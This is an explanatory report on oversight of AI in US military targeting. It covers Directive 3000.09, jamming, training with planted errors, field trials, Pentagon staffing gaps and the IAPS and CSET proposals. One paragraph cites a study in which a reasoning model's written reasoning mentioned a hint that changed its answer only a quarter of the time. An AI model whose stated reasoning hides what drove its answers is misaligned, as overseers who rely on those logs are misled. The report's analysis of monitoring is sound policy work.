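The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, listed "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from choosing new targets after losing contact, but a drone could still finish an attack on a target that a person had already selected. This seems a reasonable compromise when the target is a tank in open country, though it depends on the tracker staying on that tank.

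### Second sources and training with planted errors

A rule could require a second source before every strike. To be useful, it would have to count original observations rather than documents, since five reports may all repeat one patrol's note. It would also have to guarantee reviewers time to check. If commanders keep the old pace, reviewers may accept a copy of the first source as the second.

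Training with planted errors has some experimental support. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but the training did not fully prevent people from following wrong advice. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again.

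Airports apply the idea by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A live military system that did this would need a very reliable way to remove each false target before anyone fired at it. Separate exercises avoid that danger, but people who know they are in an exercise may pay closer attention than usual.

### Live-jamming trials and monitoring after fielding

A Small Wars Journal article recommends that systems be required to pass its proposed tests, including some with lost links, before entering service, and that independent testers have the power to block any system that fails. Managers can currently accept a known weakness as a tolerable risk. A convincing trial would run the same system with the jammer on and off, record the jammer's type and strength, and publish the number of attempts, because even n attempts without a failure leave a possible failure rate of about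 3/n.

Such trials are expensive because they need special permission to transmit, equipment that imitates the enemy's, and enough flights to separate the AI's errors from the radio's. They may also show a watching enemy which jamming works. Receivers can be tested without that risk in enclosed chambers or through cables, but a chamber is too small for a drone to fly a full attack.

Monitoring has to continue after the trial because the enemy will change tactics. Suppose staff check 100 randomly chosen labels a week and normally find about 10 errors. This count would usually vary by about 3 through chance alone (√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9)), so 20 errors would be strong evidence that something had changed. Weekly checks may be too slow, though, because a new jammer could cause errors for days before the next count.

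Pentagon practice is uneven. GAO surveyed officials about ten AI projects, including systems that recognise targets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after fielding, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of the hundreds under way.

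The division that promotes responsible AI across the Pentagon had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The working council coordinating those tasks did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, the same article reports. The Pentagon agreed to fix the staffing and define the council's duties but had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reports.

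### Recommendations and current rules

The two most detailed proposals for decision support systems come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The IAPS proposal, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, concentrates on central rules, while the CSET proposal addresses commanders in the field.

| Matter | IAPS | CSET | US rules in late 2026 |
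|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support | Commanders set the time, place and context for use | The directive covers weapons only |
| Responsibility | One named person for each engagement | Qualified operators and a responsible AI officer in each unit | Commanders and operators of weapons must use appropriate care |
| Testing | More funding and realistic simulated ranges | Regular certification of units | Testing and senior review for many autonomous weapons |
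| Records | Logs and readable reasoning | Reports of AI flaws and user mistakes | Guidelines encourage monitoring |

IAPS also wants a person to review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting. At three minutes for each of four stages, 1,000 targets would require 200 hours of work. The rule would either slow the campaign or produce more 20-second approvals, so it needs a minimum review time or a limit on the number of targets.

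The proposal to keep a model's written reasoning has a weakness, because that reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. Logs of inputs and outputs are more dependable because investigators can run the same input again.

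Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which allows a person to set a weapon's task and then let it choose targets. People often misread the directive as a ban on weapons that act without a person in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an army colonel who made this mistake in 2021. The January 2023 version requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before they are developed or deployed, unless the weapons qualify for an exemption, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*.

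On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the Pentagon's 2023 rules on autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) puts the deadline at 90 days, or early September. No revised text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version cut testing time or limited human judgement. He also asked whether an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon to turn allies against US bases (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

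Other changes point towards faster targeting. The military's targeting doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine, which was revised in April and not released publicly, calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The Pentagon maintains that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

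In a September memo on counter-drone equipment, Hegseth told approvers to reuse earlier test results and to issue interim approvals where testing suggests the risk is manageable, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Reusing results avoids duplicate tests, but it is risky for any recognition model that was tested against different jammers from those it will face.

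Purchase contracts could enforce some of these standards. Small Wars Journal recommends that suppliers document where their training data came from, measure performance under attack and keep tamper-proof logs. The Pentagon agreed in 2026 to systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases, after a separate GAO review of 13 acquisitions at four agencies.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

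Training on degraded data has the strongest evidence for use in war, because controlled tests measured its benefit on degraded images. Abstention comes next because many experiments support it, but its error rates depend on a calibration that jamming can spoil. Out-of-distribution detection ranks slightly lower because its results vary greatly with the type of unfamiliar image.

Conformal prediction and some forms of abstention have mathematical guarantees. For military use, conformal prediction still ranks below training on degraded data, abstention and out-of-distribution detection, because its guarantees either assume stable data or allow prediction sets that include every possible answer. Independent sensors and navigation checks rest on sound physics and simple probability, but their value in a particular system depends on how easily one enemy can deceive both sources. Small experiments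 on civilians support the use of planted errors. Source links have also been tested, and the results show how often a reader still needs to check.

The institutional proposals have the least evidence. IAPS and Small Wars Journal report no test of a named responsible person, testers with the power to block a system, authority to switch off a faulty model, or new purchase standards. CSET's summary gives no measured effect for unit certification, responsible AI officers or incident records. No published trial has tested origin labels on AI-written intelligence. Some of these measures are easy enough to adopt without such evidence. A force could test labels within weeks by planting false claims in exercise reports, labelling half of them, and counting how many labelled and unlabelled claims officers catch.
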